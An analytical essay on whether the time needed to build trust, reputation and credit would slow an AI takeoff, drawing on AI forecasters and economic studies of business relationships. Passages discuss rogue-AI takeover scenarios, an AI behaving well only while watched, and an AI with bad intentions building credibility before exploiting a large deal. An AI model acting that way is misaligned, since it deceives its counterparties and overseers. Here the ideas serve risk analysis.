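# Would the time needed to earn trust, reputation and credit slow an AI takeoff?

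## The argument and the terms it uses

A newly founded firm usually cannot borrow a large sum or sign a long supply contract, however able its founders are, because nobody has yet seen how it behaves. Suppose a dozen outstanding engineers start a battery company, and in its first month they ask a bank for $200 million and a lithium producer for ten years of supply at a fixed price. The bank's lending officers believe in the battery but turn down the loan because the firm has never repaid anyone. The producer won't set aside output for a customer that may be gone in three years. Instead, the bank offers a small loan and the producer a one-year contract, and both will discuss more if those go well. Economists call this common practice *starting small*. Even if the engineers were twice as clever, they would have to wait just as long for that second discussion.

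Some sceptics of a fast AI takeoff think that a very capable AI might design a factory in an afternoon and then wait years for anyone to finance, supply or license it. If they are right, the time needed to build trust limits how quickly AI can change the world, however intelligent it becomes.

### Takeoff and the intelligence explosion

*Takeoff* has two meanings. The older one is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, writes in Planned Obsolescence that this definition, which comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is unclear about both when takeoff starts and when it ends. Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by AI's effect on the outside world, specifically on physical technology such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. Her measure is how many years of progress,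 at the old human pace, would fit into one calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields. On the fast view, AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, and inventions that would have taken people centuries then take months, weeks or days. On the "slow" view, the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect research to go modestly faster and no takeoff at all.

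The trust argument is mostly about takeoff in this second sense, measured by effects on the world, because an AI company can copy and retrain software on chips it already owns without needing anything from outsiders.

An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress speeds up. On Cotra's slow view, the loop gets going only once machines have taken over the whole chain of production behind AI, including physical facilities such as chip plants and power stations. These have owners, suppliers and permits, so if that view is correct, trust could hold back the growth of AI's abilities too.

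How much a delay matters depends on where it occurs. A *serial bottleneck* is a step that must finish before the next can start and that extra workers or faster thinking cannot shorten. An example is waiting to see whether a borrower repays a two-year loan at the end of its term, since the contract fixes the date. Reading the loan application is not a serial bottleneck, because a faster reader finishes sooner. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the *generation time*. It shows that growth towards a vertical asymptote (roughly, infinite capability at a finite date) is impossible unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. A fixed wait inside the loop would therefore rule out that kind of growth.

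It would still allow a lot of other growth. If each trip multiplies capability by *k* and takes at least *T* years, then *t* years allow at most *t/T* trips, and capability grows by a factor of at most *k*^(*t/T*). For example, if each trip took at least two years and multiplied capability by ten (both numbers are invented), capability could still grow by a factor of 100,000 in ten years.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) breaks the case for imminent superintelligence into three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world very shortly after they arrive. Williams sympathises with the sceptics but thinks their arguments show at most that the believers are wrong about speed and scale. This is true of the trust argument,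 which bears chiefly on the third claim and, even if sound, shows only that the transformation would come later.

### Trust, track record, reputation, credit history and relationship

People use these words almost interchangeably, and the argument goes wrong if they stay blurred.

A *counterparty* is the other side of a deal, such as a lender, supplier, customer, partner or official. *Trust* is a counterparty's willingness to risk a loss if the other side behaves badly. A pawnbroker who holds a gold watch worth twice the loan therefore needs hardly any trust, because the watch covers the loss. The watch is a *substitute for trust*, an arrangement that protects the counterparty without relying on a track record. A *track record* is the observed history of what someone did and how it turned out. *Reputation* is what third parties believe about someone, based partly on that record and partly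 on what others say. A *credit history* is a standardised, shared track record of borrowing and repayment. A *relationship* is the series of dealings between two particular parties. Sociologists call the dependence of business on such continuing ties *embeddedness*.

A person can have money, a track record, a relationship or a reputation and still lack credit or trust, as two made-up examples show. A nurse has $60,000 in savings and has rented the same flat for fifteen years, always paying on the first of the month. Her landlord trusts her enough that he would happily lend her his car. But she has never borrowed, so the credit bureau has no file on her, and a card issuer that relies on such files may well reject her application. The second example is a builder with a long track record, who is widely known because his firm abandoned three half-finished apartment blocks, so nobody will pay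 him a deposit.

So being well known is not the same as being trusted, and a good record helps little with a counterparty who cannot see it. A popular AI model could face both problems if millions of people know its name but no lender has ever seen it repay a loan.

But people trust some newcomers from the first day. A new subsidiary of an old bank has no record, but depositors bring it their savings because they know the parent. This is *borrowed reputation*, the trust a newcomer gets because someone already trusted endorses, owns, employs or guarantees it.

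### The argument in five premises

No author seems to have stated the argument whole. Reconstructed from its scattered pieces, it runs like this:

1. Consequential deals (large loans, long supply contracts, partnerships, grants of access) depend on trust.
2. Trust depends on a track record.
3. A track record takes calendar time that intelligence cannot shorten.
4. An AI starts without a track record, and it cannot borrow one, replace it with something else or forge it.
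5. Takeoff requires such deals.

The conclusion is that takeoff can go no faster than trust grows.

The argument is valid only if "such deals" means the same thing throughout the list, and the meaning can easily shift. Suppose nine in ten lenders insist on a track record and the tenth will lend against collateral. Loans then generally depend on trust, but the AI can still borrow from the tenth lender. The need for trust can limit takeoff only if it applies to the deals that takeoff requires, and to every counterparty who could supply them. Evidence about what lenders typically do is not enough to establish this.

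The argument depends mostly on the claim that an AI cannot borrow, replace or forge a record. It fails if an AI can do any one of these for the deals that matter. The term "an AI" is also ambiguous. It could mean a system that acts on its own account, with its own name on the contract, or a system that an established company uses, in which case the customer signs with the company and may never ask whether an AI drew up the plans. The claim that an AI starts with no record is far more plausible for a system acting on its own account.

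The premise about calendar time leaves the length of the wait unspecified. The simplest reason a record is slow to build is that loans fall due on fixed dates, but the premise would be true whether the wait was three months or fifteen years. Only the fifteen-year wait would make much difference to a takeoff that takes years anyway.

### Who has argued something close to this

The closest thing to a popular statement of the argument is *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, which the journalist Timothy B. Lee published in Understanding AI in May 2023. Lee finds an intelligence explosion "entirely plausible" but doubts that superintelligence would quickly give an AI the power to take over the world, partly because of how persuasion works. People trust longtime friends over strangers, and a conversation in person tends to persuade them better than a phone call or an email.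 An AI would have no friends or family and could not meet anyone in person. It might trick some gullible people into sending it money, but a takeover would need co-conspirators who help for months or years and keep it secret from the people close to them. Lee finds it hard to imagine an AI inspiring that loyalty in many people.

Lee's historical example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in 1939 that nuclear fission could make a new kind of bomb. Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, and the project that followed took six years, billions of dollars and tens of thousands of people. In 1945 President Truman decided how to use the result. The example supports Lee's point that a clever idea needs other people's resources. It fits less well with the claim that a newcomer cannot borrow a reputation, because Szilard got Albert Einstein to sign the letter.

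Lee concludes that an AI takeover would be a "gradual, multi-decade process". His timeline depends mainly on robotics. Few if any machines in 2023 could mend a power line or replace a failing server, and he thought it might take a few decades before robots did a large share of physical work. The essay does not estimate how long an AI would need to win people's trust.

Replying to readers in the comments on Understanding AI, Lee supposed that an AI had a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers, and asked how it would build an army. He argued that a large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and that the local authorities would want to meet the CEO and hear what the factory is for. Recruits would work out what they were building, and some would tell the government. This is a good objection to a secret robot army but a much weaker one to an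 ordinary factory, whose owner can send a human CEO to the meeting and answer truthfully. The officials in Lee's example also want to meet someone and hear an explanation, which is easier to provide than ten years of accounts.

Lee's most direct remark about speed is one sentence in the comments under a later article in Understanding AI. A reader asked why an AI could not persuade people to hand over the knowledge that companies keep in private databases and in their employees' heads. Lee answered that it could, but not "that much faster than a human would", and that a firm whose employees kept getting oddly specific questions from a stranger would tell them to stop talking. He offers no evidence for his claim about speed beyond the plausibility of this scenario.

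Lee has not withdrawn any of this, but he has largely stopped relying on it. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, his 2025 Understanding AI review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he still calls the step from intelligence to power the weakest link. He argues that gaining real-world experience takes time and resources, and that a rogue AI would be at a material disadvantage against governments and large corporations. The review omits the point about friends and strangers. In a 2026 debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss when AI systems could keep themselves running and growing with no people at all. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median is fifty years, with less than a 10% chance within twenty. He cites the clumsiness of robot hands, the cost of repairs and the know-how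 that workers never write down. Trust comes up only in passing, when Lee allows that an AI could run a whole society through willing humans with cameras and earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. He doubts that the humans would put up with it.

The other main source, Katja Grace's older *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity. One is the assumption that intelligence outweighs every other advantage. Grace points out that money, social standing, allies and "evident trustworthiness" also bring power, and that an AI is not guaranteed any of them. As rough evidence that intelligence alone gives people only a limited advantage, she notes that those with an IQ of 130 earn perhaps $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average and that Mensa "isn't a major force in the world". What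 a person can do depends heavily on whether others employ, pay and listen to them and grant them rights, and people may choose to give an AI very little of this.

Elsewhere in the essay, Grace considers AI systems as employees and calls them intrinsically untrustworthy, because nobody understands them well enough to be sure what they value or how they will act. This is a drawback for an employer even when the system is loyal, since the employer can't know that it is. Where trustworthiness matters and the AI is only somewhat better than people with good software tools, employers will often choose the people. Grace accepts that they may take the risk when the AI is much better.

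The battery company's engineers will build a track record with time, but Grace's employer has a different problem, because it has no way of checking what is inside the system. Years of good conduct might not settle that, if the system had reason to behave well only while people were watching. A reliable test of an AI's values would remove the difficulty as soon as it appeared. So Grace supports the idea that trust matters a great deal, but gives almost no support to the idea that it must take calendar time to earn. She does not mention trust when she discusses how fast AI might improve, in another part of the essay. She also presents the whole list as provisional, a set of holes she sees in the argument, some of which she thinks others may already have filled.

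Lee and Grace were writing mainly about whether AI could take power from people, and a claim about growth needs further support. An AI bent on takeover has to hide its purpose and keep control of whatever it builds. A company that uses AI to design and build solar plants has to do neither, and it already has a legal name, a bank and perhaps forty years of accounts. Grace expects that people would plausibly own and run the AI systems and keep the proceeds. In that world, an AI's lack of standing keeps it from gaining power but may not slow the economy. To argue that takeoff would be slower, someone has to show either that established companies would face the same barrier when they act on an AI's plans, or that takeoff depends on AI systems dealing in their own names. They also have to show that the wait is one of calendar time and that the deals in question can't be avoided.

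Others do write about pace. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss how institutions in general slow things down, and trust is part of that. The writer Sarah Constantin argues more specifically that an AI meant to invent things for chipmakers or drug companies would need their private research data, and would have to build credibility through pilot programmes before they let it work freely. She also says, as Lee and Grace do not, that the AI would start almost from scratch with each new client. If she is right, the delay recurs with every client, except where a reputation earned with one helps win over the next. Elsewhere, in *Rethinking AI*, Constantin admits that she "seriously underrated the AI industry", though she still holds that experimental science and hardware engineering need real experiments.

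## How far large deals depend on past dealings

The argument's first two premises are that important deals depend on trust and that trust depends on a track record. Sociologists have studied this since the 1960s, mostly by asking managers whom they buy from and why, and economists later analyzed records of shipments and payments. The evidence for these premises is fairly strong for everyday trade between firms. It is weaker for the very large deals that a takeoff would need, and some of it counts against the premises.

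### Firms that ignore their own contracts

In *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, the law professor Stewart Macaulay (1963) reported on interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. Nearly all the companies had plants in Wisconsin. He wanted to know when firms use contracts, meaning careful planning for what might go wrong, backed by the threat of legal action. Often they used neither the planning nor the threat. One large maker of packaging checked its orders from a few days in each of four years and found that between 59.5% and 75% had no agreed terms or no binding contract. The company printed each customer's design on the packaging, so it could do nothing with the packaging if an order fell through.

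Firms were even less inclined to use the law once something had gone wrong. All ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked about cancelling orders expected to be able to cancel if they covered the seller's main expenses, although the law also entitled the seller to the lost profit. Only five of twelve purchasing agents had been in a dispute in which both sides brought lawyers, and none had been in a case that went through trial. One of them said that if you want to do business again, "you don't read legalistic contract clauses at each other".

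Part of Macaulay's explanation supports the trust argument. A salesman and a purchasing agent may have dealt with each other for five to 25 years. Their bosses may belong to the same country club, and people at trade meetings gossip about suppliers who let customers down. But he also lists protections that need no shared past. Buyers can test most manufactured products, split an order between two suppliers, insure against a failure or hold back payment until they are satisfied. Above all, each side wants future orders. A newcomer can want those as much as an old customer does, though it may struggle to convince anyone that it will still be in business.

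Macaulay found that firms plan most carefully when a deal is outside their ordinary business, when the work is complex and long-running, or when a default would do great harm. In one of the largest deals in his study, the $65 million sale of the Empire State Building, more than 100 attorneys representing 34 parties produced a 400-page contract. A long contract doesn't remove the need for trust, since suing a customer with no assets would recover little. Still, the use of so many lawyers suggests that the largest deals don't depend mainly on long acquaintance.

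Macaulay called his findings tentative and warned that his sample, in which 17 of the companies made machinery, could be badly biased. He also asked mostly about how firms treat existing partners, so his findings are weak evidence of how they choose new ones.

### Why people prefer partners they know

The sociologist Mark Granovetter drew on Macaulay's interviews for a general theory in *Economic Action and Social Structure* (1985). He asked why fraud isn't widespread in business, given how much people could gain by it, and thought economists had two poor answers.

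One answer was that institutions such as contracts, deferred pay and chains of command make cheating not worthwhile. Granovetter objects that these arrangements substitute for trust rather than produce it, so a rational person with no other restraint would keep looking for clever ways around them. The cleverer the other party, the more serious this problem is, so it should worry anyone dealing with a very capable AI. The other answer was that people share a general morality. Granovetter agrees that they do, since otherwise nobody would hand a petrol station attendant $20 for $5 worth of fuel. But he thinks morality is the main explanation only in cases like a traveller tipping in a roadside restaurant, where the two parties are strangers, will probably never meet again and have no acquaintances in common. Even there, he doubts that morality would be enough if the sum were large.

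His own answer is embeddedness, meaning that people stay honest, and expect honesty, mainly because of particular relationships and the networks these form. It helps to be told that someone is reliable, but it helps more to hear it from a trusted friend who has dealt with the person, and most to have dealt with the person oneself. Information from one's own dealings is detailed and takes little effort to get. A partner who expects more business also loses money by cheating, and business acquaintances often become friends.

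If this ranking is right, trust transfers poorly from one counterparty to the next. This supports Constantin's claim that an AI would have to start almost from scratch with each client. But a friend's report ranks second, and a friend can give one in a single phone call.

Granovetter cites Robert Eccles's study of house-building in Massachusetts, where general contractors seldom used more than two or three subcontractors in any one trade, no matter how many projects they had or how many others were available. Eccles described such lasting ties as typical of construction where no regulation requires competitive bidding. So it seems that requiring competitive bidding can break these ties without stopping construction.

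Granovetter accepts that relationships don't always keep people honest, and that trust can create the opportunity for fraud. An embezzler, for example, must first be trusted with the accounts. Diamond merchants seal deals with a handshake because they watch one another closely, but the owner of one diamond company still cheated a finance firm with invoices for fictitious sales, then had an employee murdered for talking to investigators. Granovetter also notes that confidence tricksters sometimes keep up a false relationship for a long time. On this view, a counterparty would have reason to want a good record from an AI, but that record wouldn't make dealing with it entirely safe.

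### The New York dress trade

The garment industry is a hard test for the theory because opening a workshop costs little and a manufacturer can choose among hundreds of similar ones, so friendship should matter very little. For *The Sources and Consequences of Embeddedness for the Economic Performance of Organizations*, Brian Uzzi (1996) spent 117 hours interviewing 43 people at 23 New York firms with annual sales from $500,000 to $1 billion. He then used a trade union's records of who sent work to whom among the city's "better dress" firms.

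The people he interviewed distinguished "market" relationships, where only the price mattered, from "close" ones, where the two firms trusted each other, shared detailed information and solved problems together. One chief executive said trust is so important because a manufacturer might send a contractor enough fabric for 500 garments, get 480 garments back and have no way to find out whether the contractor, the trucker or a miscount was to blame.

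Close relationships usually began with a referral or an earlier personal tie, followed by a trial period. One contractor told Uzzi that he had charged 40 cents a garment, for work worth 80, to cut fabric for a manufacturer he barely knew. She offered no contract, collateral or promise of further orders, but a mutual friend had asked him to help. General reputation counted for less than Uzzi expected, because firms came and went quickly and people contradicted one another about them. One interviewee said some manufacturers could "play hit-and-run for years" before their reputation caught up with them.

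This strongly supports the idea that trust matters, but it counts somewhat against the idea that trust takes long to get, because Diana could immediately use the history between Norman and the contractor.

To test whether close ties helped firms survive, Uzzi (1997), in *Social Structure and Competition in Interfirm Networks*, measured closeness by squaring the share of a contractor's work that went to each manufacturer and adding the squares. A contractor that did 40%, 50% and 10% of its work for three manufacturers scores 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.42, and one that worked for a single manufacturer scores 1. Of 484 contractors, 125 closed during 1991. Contractors tied into networks were more likely to survive than those with only arm's-length ties, but only up to a threshold, beyond which the effect reversed. Uzzi explains that firms that rely too heavily on close ties become vulnerable to outside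 shocks and miss information from beyond their circle. An economy in which firms dealt only with established partners would be worse off, and newcomers would sometimes have something to offer that those partners did not.

The trading records are also evidence against Granovetter's claim that the anonymous market of economic theory is virtually nonexistent. Uzzi counted 1,093 ties between 91 manufacturers and 504 contractors. More than 80% of the ties each accounted for a tenth or less of the manufacturer's business, and he classed ties that small as arm's-length. He warns that the count could mislead, because a few close ties may account for much of the total work. Even so, the firms kept many small, impersonal dealings alongside their close ties.

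### Whether time builds trust or good partners just last longer

Uzzi admits that his numbers alone can't show what caused what. Reliable contractors might both survive and attract steady customers, even if close relationships don't help them survive. The same problem applies to any study that finds more trust in older relationships. Trust may grow as partners do more business, or bad partners may drop out early and leave only the good ones.

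Suppose a supplier takes on 100 customers. Eighty always pay and twenty are unreliable, and each year half of the remaining unreliable ones default and lose their accounts. After three years, the share of reliable customers has risen from 80% to 97%, although no customer has become more reliable. If long relationships are more dependable only because unreliable partners have dropped out, an AI firm that is reliable from the start just needs a way to show it, and a quicker test would work as well as three years of dealings. But if repeated dealings make partners more dependable, because friendships form or because each has more business to lose, the AI firm has to go through them.

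McMillan and Woodruff (1999), in *Interfirm Relationships and Informal Credit in Vietnam*, studied private firms at a time when the country had no credit bureaus or contract laws, according to a press release on Newswise. They measured trust by supplier credit, the extent to which a firm let a customer take goods now and pay later. Customers of longer standing got more credit, as the trust argument predicts, but so did customers whom the supplier had checked beforehand and customers found through business networks. The advantage from networks lasted, which McMillan and Woodruff take as a sign that members punish those who default. Firms also gave more credit to customers who would have trouble finding another supplier. Such customers have a reason to pay from the first day, even with no record. The link between duration and credit is a correlation, and the departure of bad payers could account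 for some or all of it.

Custom software is hard to judge in advance because the customer may not know exactly what it wants until it sees the result. In *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, Banerjee and Duflo (2000) collected data on 230 projects by 125 Indian software firms. Both the original contracts and the outcomes after renegotiation varied with firm traits that are plausibly linked to reputation. This is good evidence that customers treat firms differently depending on their reputation. But because the study compares different firms, it can't show whether they built their reputations through years of work or whether the better firms were the ones that survived.

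The most informative case is that of Kenya's rose exporters, who sell partly through long-standing relationships with foreign buyers, without enforceable contracts, and partly on a spot market, where anyone can buy at the day's price. When ethnic violence suddenly cut supply, each exporter had to choose which buyers to supply. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015), in *The Value of Relationships*, used those choices to study what the relationships were worth.

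An exporter who ships *q* roses to a regular buyer at price *p* when the spot price is *s* gives up (*s* − *p*) × *q*. Macchiavello and Morjaria argue in a 2010 draft that the relationship must be worth more than this to the exporter, who would otherwise have sold the roses on the spot market. If the regular price were 20 cents a rose, the spot price 30 cents and the shipment 50,000 roses (invented figures), the relationship would have to be worth over $5,000.

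The value of a relationship increased with its age, but deliveries during the crisis were highest in relationships of middling age and lower in both the newest and the oldest. This is probably because a seller has little to lose with a new buyer and has already shown an old one that it is reliable. Macchiavello and Morjaria say that models based only on enforcement or on insurance between partners can't explain this pattern, but a model in which buyers are still learning how reliable the seller is can.

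Both explanations seem to apply to the rose trade. Buyers learned about sellers over time. In an earlier version of the paper, Macchiavello and Morjaria also report that relationships in which the seller was reliable during the shock were more likely to survive afterwards, so some old relationships lasted because of that reliability. Morjaria told the American Economic Association that "these relationships take time, they are not just going to blossom". That may be true, but buyers probably learned things from one crisis that they would not have learned from several calm seasons.

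Antràs and Foley (2015), in *Poultry in Motion*, analysed individual transactions of an American exporter that shipped to customers around the world. Customers in countries with weak contract enforcement typically had to finance their purchases themselves. As a customer built up a relationship with the exporter, it became less likely to have to pay in advance. Some of this could again be due to bad customers leaving, but an exporter very likely learns something from watching a customer pay.

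A record of past dealings got these customers better terms, but new customers could also buy chicken if they had the cash. Going without credit can still hurt buyers. During the financial crisis, customers who had been paying in advance cut their purchases more than others did. Lack of credit would affect an AI company with plenty of money much less than the battery start-up with none.

All these studies follow firms that were trading, so they miss strangers whom everybody refused to deal with. They may therefore understate how often the lack of a track record prevents a deal, which favours sceptics who doubt that the need to earn trust would slow a takeoff. The studies also concern dresses, roses, software and poultry, and their results may not apply to a chip plant.

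### Large-scale trade between strangers

A person who buys shares on a stock exchange doesn't know who is selling them. The shares are all alike, the trade settles quickly under the exchange's rules, and a clearing house guarantees it if either side defaults. An auction of scrap copper is similar, because the buyer can weigh and assay the metal. A public tender opens a contract to firms the buyer has never dealt with, but many buyers ask bidders to list similar projects they have completed.

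Markets like these often exist alongside trading relationships for the same product. *The Value of Relational Contracts*, another early version of the Kenyan study, describes both in the flower trade. An exporter with no regular buyers can sell today's roses today. So a newcomer could sell a great deal, perhaps at a lower or less steady price, even though there is evidence that most established growers value their regular buyers.

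Shortages make it harder for a newcomer to buy. Macaulay mentions that after the Second World War, sellers were rationing goods and buyers needed a reserve of goodwill to get any. Antràs and Foley found that the poultry exporter became more likely to demand cash in advance from new customers during the financial crisis. Shortages may help a newcomer that is selling, since one of Uzzi's manufacturers said he would try an unknown contractor only when he was very busy. A fast takeoff would presumably involve shortages. An AI-run design firm might then find customers willing to try it, while an AI-run factory might have to wait behind older customers for transformers and chips.

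### When a deal needs a record

Macaulay's account of when firms write careful contracts, and why they can usually do without them, suggests four questions about any deal. How much could the counterparty lose? How hard is it to check beforehand what the other side is offering or promising? How long would it take for a failure to become apparent? And how much of the harm would a court be unable to put right?

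A simple formula shows how the answers combine. Let *p* be the counterparty's estimate of the chance that the other side behaves badly, and *L* the loss if it does. Let *d* be the chance of catching the problem beforehand, *e* the fraction of the loss that the counterparty can avoid because trouble shows early, and *r* the fraction of the remainder that it can recover in court. The expected loss is then

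*p* × *L* × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *e*) × (1 − *r*)

and the deal is worth making if the expected gain is larger. A track record works by lowering *p*. If any of the other factors is close to zero, *p* hardly matters and a stranger will do.

As an invented example, suppose a supplier would make $300,000 on a deal and could lose $10 million. With no protection, it should refuse any customer whose chance of behaving badly is above 3%, and it would want a long record before believing the chance was that low. Three modest protections, with *d*, *e* and *r* each one half, would cut the exposure to an eighth, or $1.25 million, and the supplier could then accept a customer whose chance of behaving badly was as high as 24%. The formula understates the danger of losses that would bankrupt the supplier, because it uses averages and a bankrupt firm can't recover its losses on later deals. Very high stakes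 therefore call for a better record than the formula implies. The formula also takes *d* as given, but a very capable AI with bad intentions might be good at passing the check.

The table applies the four questions to four things an unknown AI company might want to buy. The judgements are illustrative and are made from the point of view of the seller, who has to decide whether to deal with the company.

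| Purchase | Possible loss | Checking beforehand | When trouble shows | Legal remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing by the hour | A few days' unpaid use | Easy: the payment card works or it doesn't | Within days | Hardly worth using |
| Electricity for an existing building | One or two unpaid bills | Fairly easy | At the next bill | Good, and the supplier can cut off the power |
| A custom chip order | Factory time, and chips that nobody else wants | Possible in part, from the buyer's accounts | Months later, at delivery | Useful only if the buyer still has money |
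| Access to a hospital's patient data | Patients' privacy | Very hard | Perhaps years later, perhaps never | Poor: damages don't make the data private again |

A customer renting computing by the hour needs almost no payment history, because the provider can cut off service before losing much. With so little at risk, weak legal remedies make no difference. The provider may still want to know what the customer is running, because dangerous uses could cause losses larger than a few days' unpaid bills.

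Electricity is similar for an ordinary building. But a new data centre may need its own substation and a power station to feed it, and if the customer disappears after three years, the utility is left with equipment meant to last for decades. A computing provider takes the same kind of risk if it has to build a data centre for one customer's order. So a stranger may be able to buy the cheap, anonymous version of a product but not the version large enough to matter for takeoff.

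The custom chip order resembles the packaging in Macaulay's study, since the maker can't sell one customer's design to another. The risk is mostly financial, and the buyer can remove most of it by paying in advance. Paying in advance does less to shorten the buyer's wait, because a factory with more orders than it can fill may still serve its regular customers first, hoping to be selling to them in ten years.

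Of the four, the hospital has the best reason to insist on a track record. It can't easily see what a company will do with a copy of its files, and it might learn of a leak long after the company has closed. A large payment would not protect the patients. But the hospital can greatly reduce the risk by keeping the files on its own computers, letting the AI run approved analyses there and checking the results before they leave. It can then reasonably agree to work with a company it has known for a much shorter time.

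## Why a track record takes time to build

Several things can delay a bank that wants to see the battery company repay a small loan before granting a large one. The bank needs enough repayments to rule out luck, and must wait for each to fall due. It may also hold back the large loan on purpose, so that a cheat would have to behave well for longer than the large loan is worth. Its staff have limited time to study the file. Its rules may also require three years of accounts, whatever the staff think of the company.

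The premise that intelligence can't shorten this wait has to be assessed separately for each of the five causes. An AI company might think faster than its rivals, run thousands of copies of its system or have more money, and each advantage helps with some causes but not others.

### The number of deals and the time each one takes

Suppose a buyer wants to be 95% confident that a supplier fails on fewer than 1% of its orders. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the probability of *n* successful orders in a row would be 0.99^*n*. This probability first falls below 5% at *n* = 299, so the buyer needs to see 299 orders in a row without a failure. A supplier with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to get that far.

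The number of failure-free trials needed is roughly three divided by the acceptable failure rate. A hospital that would tolerate only one failure in 10,000 would need almost 30,000 of them. A single failure lengthens the test, from 299 trials to 473 in the buyer's case.

Many deals need a much shorter record. The supplier in the earlier example could accept a customer with a 3% chance of behaving badly, or a 24% chance if it had three modest protections. To be 95% confident that the chance was no higher, it would want 99 clean deals without the protections but only 11 with them.

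How long the buyer's 299 orders take depends on how many can run at once. If each order takes 90 days to resolve, running them one after another takes 26,910 days, or about 74 years. Running thirty at a time takes ten rounds, or 900 days. Running them all at once takes 90 days, and extra copies or staff can't shorten that, because the buyer still has to wait to see how the orders turn out. The 90 days are a *calendar-bound delay*, a wait set by events or rules in the world.

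That delay varies widely between businesses. If an AI translates a document and the customer needs ten minutes to check it, 299 jobs in a row take about 50 hours. A design fault in a bridge may take decades to appear. Some long deals provide evidence early, since a borrower who owes monthly interest on a five-year loan can miss the first payment after a month. But a newcomer can't always avoid the wait by choosing quick deals, because a bank learns little about a ten-year loan from 299 overnight ones.

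Running the trials side by side also exposes the buyers to a larger loss. If each deal puts $10,000 at risk, a cheat dealing with one buyer at a time can take $10,000 before other buyers find out, whereas a cheat with 299 deals open can take $2.99 million. The buyers also have to pool their results, or each will have seen only one deal.

### What the calculation assumes

The figure of 299 depends on the assumptions that the trials are independent, that the supplier's conduct is stable and that its conduct in small deals predicts its conduct in large ones.

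When a newcomer hurries, the assumption most likely to fail is that orders succeed or fail independently. A supplier might fill every order properly in nine quarters out of ten but fail badly in the tenth, when a certain raw material runs short. If buyers place all 299 orders in one quarter, they have a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one bad quarter, they would have to watch for 29 quarters, or more than seven years, because placing more orders doesn't make the shortage come any sooner. Buyers of Kenyan roses had a similar problem in calm seasons.

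Copies of one AI system may also fail together, because they share the same weaknesses. And the system's conduct may change if the developer replaces the model halfway through the test.

How someone handles small deals is a fairly safe guide to how they will handle large ones when failures are honest mistakes. A courier that loses one small parcel in fifty probably loses large ones at a similar rate. But small deals are not a safe guide when the other side chooses when to fail.

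### Cheats who behave well

In the earlier example of a supplier with 100 customers, the twenty unreliable ones gradually revealed themselves by defaulting. Suppose instead that those twenty all pay promptly for three years to get higher credit limits, and plan to default together in the fourth. After three years, all 100 customers have spotless records, but the share who are reliable is still 80%. The supplier can learn about a customer's reliability from a payment only if reliable customers are more likely to make it than unreliable ones.

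Economists worked out the logic of such behaviour by studying a puzzle about threats from the game theorist Reinhard Selten. A chain store has branches in several towns. In one town after another, a rival decides whether to open a shop. If the rival opens, the chain can share the market and earn nothing extra, or start a price war and lose 1. If the rival stays away, the chain earns more than 1. A price war in the first town seems worthwhile if it scares off later rivals. But in the last town there is nobody left to scare, so the chain will share the market, and the rival there knows this. A price war in the second-last town therefore can't deter the last rival, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town. If everybody is certain that the chain only wants profit, it can't gain a reputation for toughness.

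Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a tiny doubt changes this. If rivals think there is a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars, even a chain that hates them has a reason to fight, because giving in once would reveal the truth and every later rival would open a shop. With *n* towns left, the rival stays away if it thinks the chance of facing a chain that enjoys fighting is greater than *b*^*n*. Here *b* is the rival's gain from opening without a fight, on a scale where a price war would cost it 1. If *b* is one half, a chance of one in a thousand is enough to keep rivals out when ten towns remain. A chain that hates price wars starts giving in only near the end.

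The same reasoning applies to honesty. A dishonest supplier has reason to act honestly while many profitable deals lie ahead, and to cheat when few are left. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached similar results for the chain store and suggested that reputations would work in much the same way in lending and in choosing product quality. They found that a reputation is worth more, and justifies greater sacrifices, when its owner can use it sooner and more often.

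A long record of good conduct may show little about a supplier's character and still protect its customers, because even a dishonest supplier has a reason to keep delivering if it expects to earn enough from future deals. Customers are at risk when the supplier can take more in one deal than it expects to earn from all later ones. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an agent who builds credibility by providing useful services and can then exploit it. An AI with bad intentions might do this when it gets a deal so large that it no longer needs anyone's trust.

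In these models, a reputation can sometimes form quickly. Milgrom and Roberts calculated how many rivals would challenge a chain that always fights. At most four will if rivals can earn at least three-quarters as much elsewhere as they would by opening unopposed, and at first see a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain always fights. Even if they start at one in a billion, at most fourteen will, however many towns there are. These numbers are far below 299 because a price war is expensive, so each one is evidence that the chain is tougher than rivals thought. A newcomer could likewise earn trust in a few deals if a cheat would lose a lot by passing each test.

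### How long a cheat will wait

Kreps and Wilson found that a sufficiently impatient chain store gives in the first time a rival opens. Similarly, a very impatient borrower would default on the first small loan. Whether a more patient borrower defaults depends partly on how long the test lasts.

As an invented example, suppose a cheat can take $10 million now, or behave well for *T* periods and then take $100 million. The cheat has a *discount factor* of 0.9 per period, which means that $100 a period from now is worth as much to it as $90 today. Waiting pays as long as

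100 × 0.9^*T* > 10

To this cheat, a $100 million loan 21 periods away is worth $10.9 million today, but one 22 periods away is worth only $9.8 million, which is less than the $10 million small loan. If the bank makes newcomers wait 22 periods for the large loan, the cheat will default on the small one, and the bank will lose $10 million instead of $100 million.

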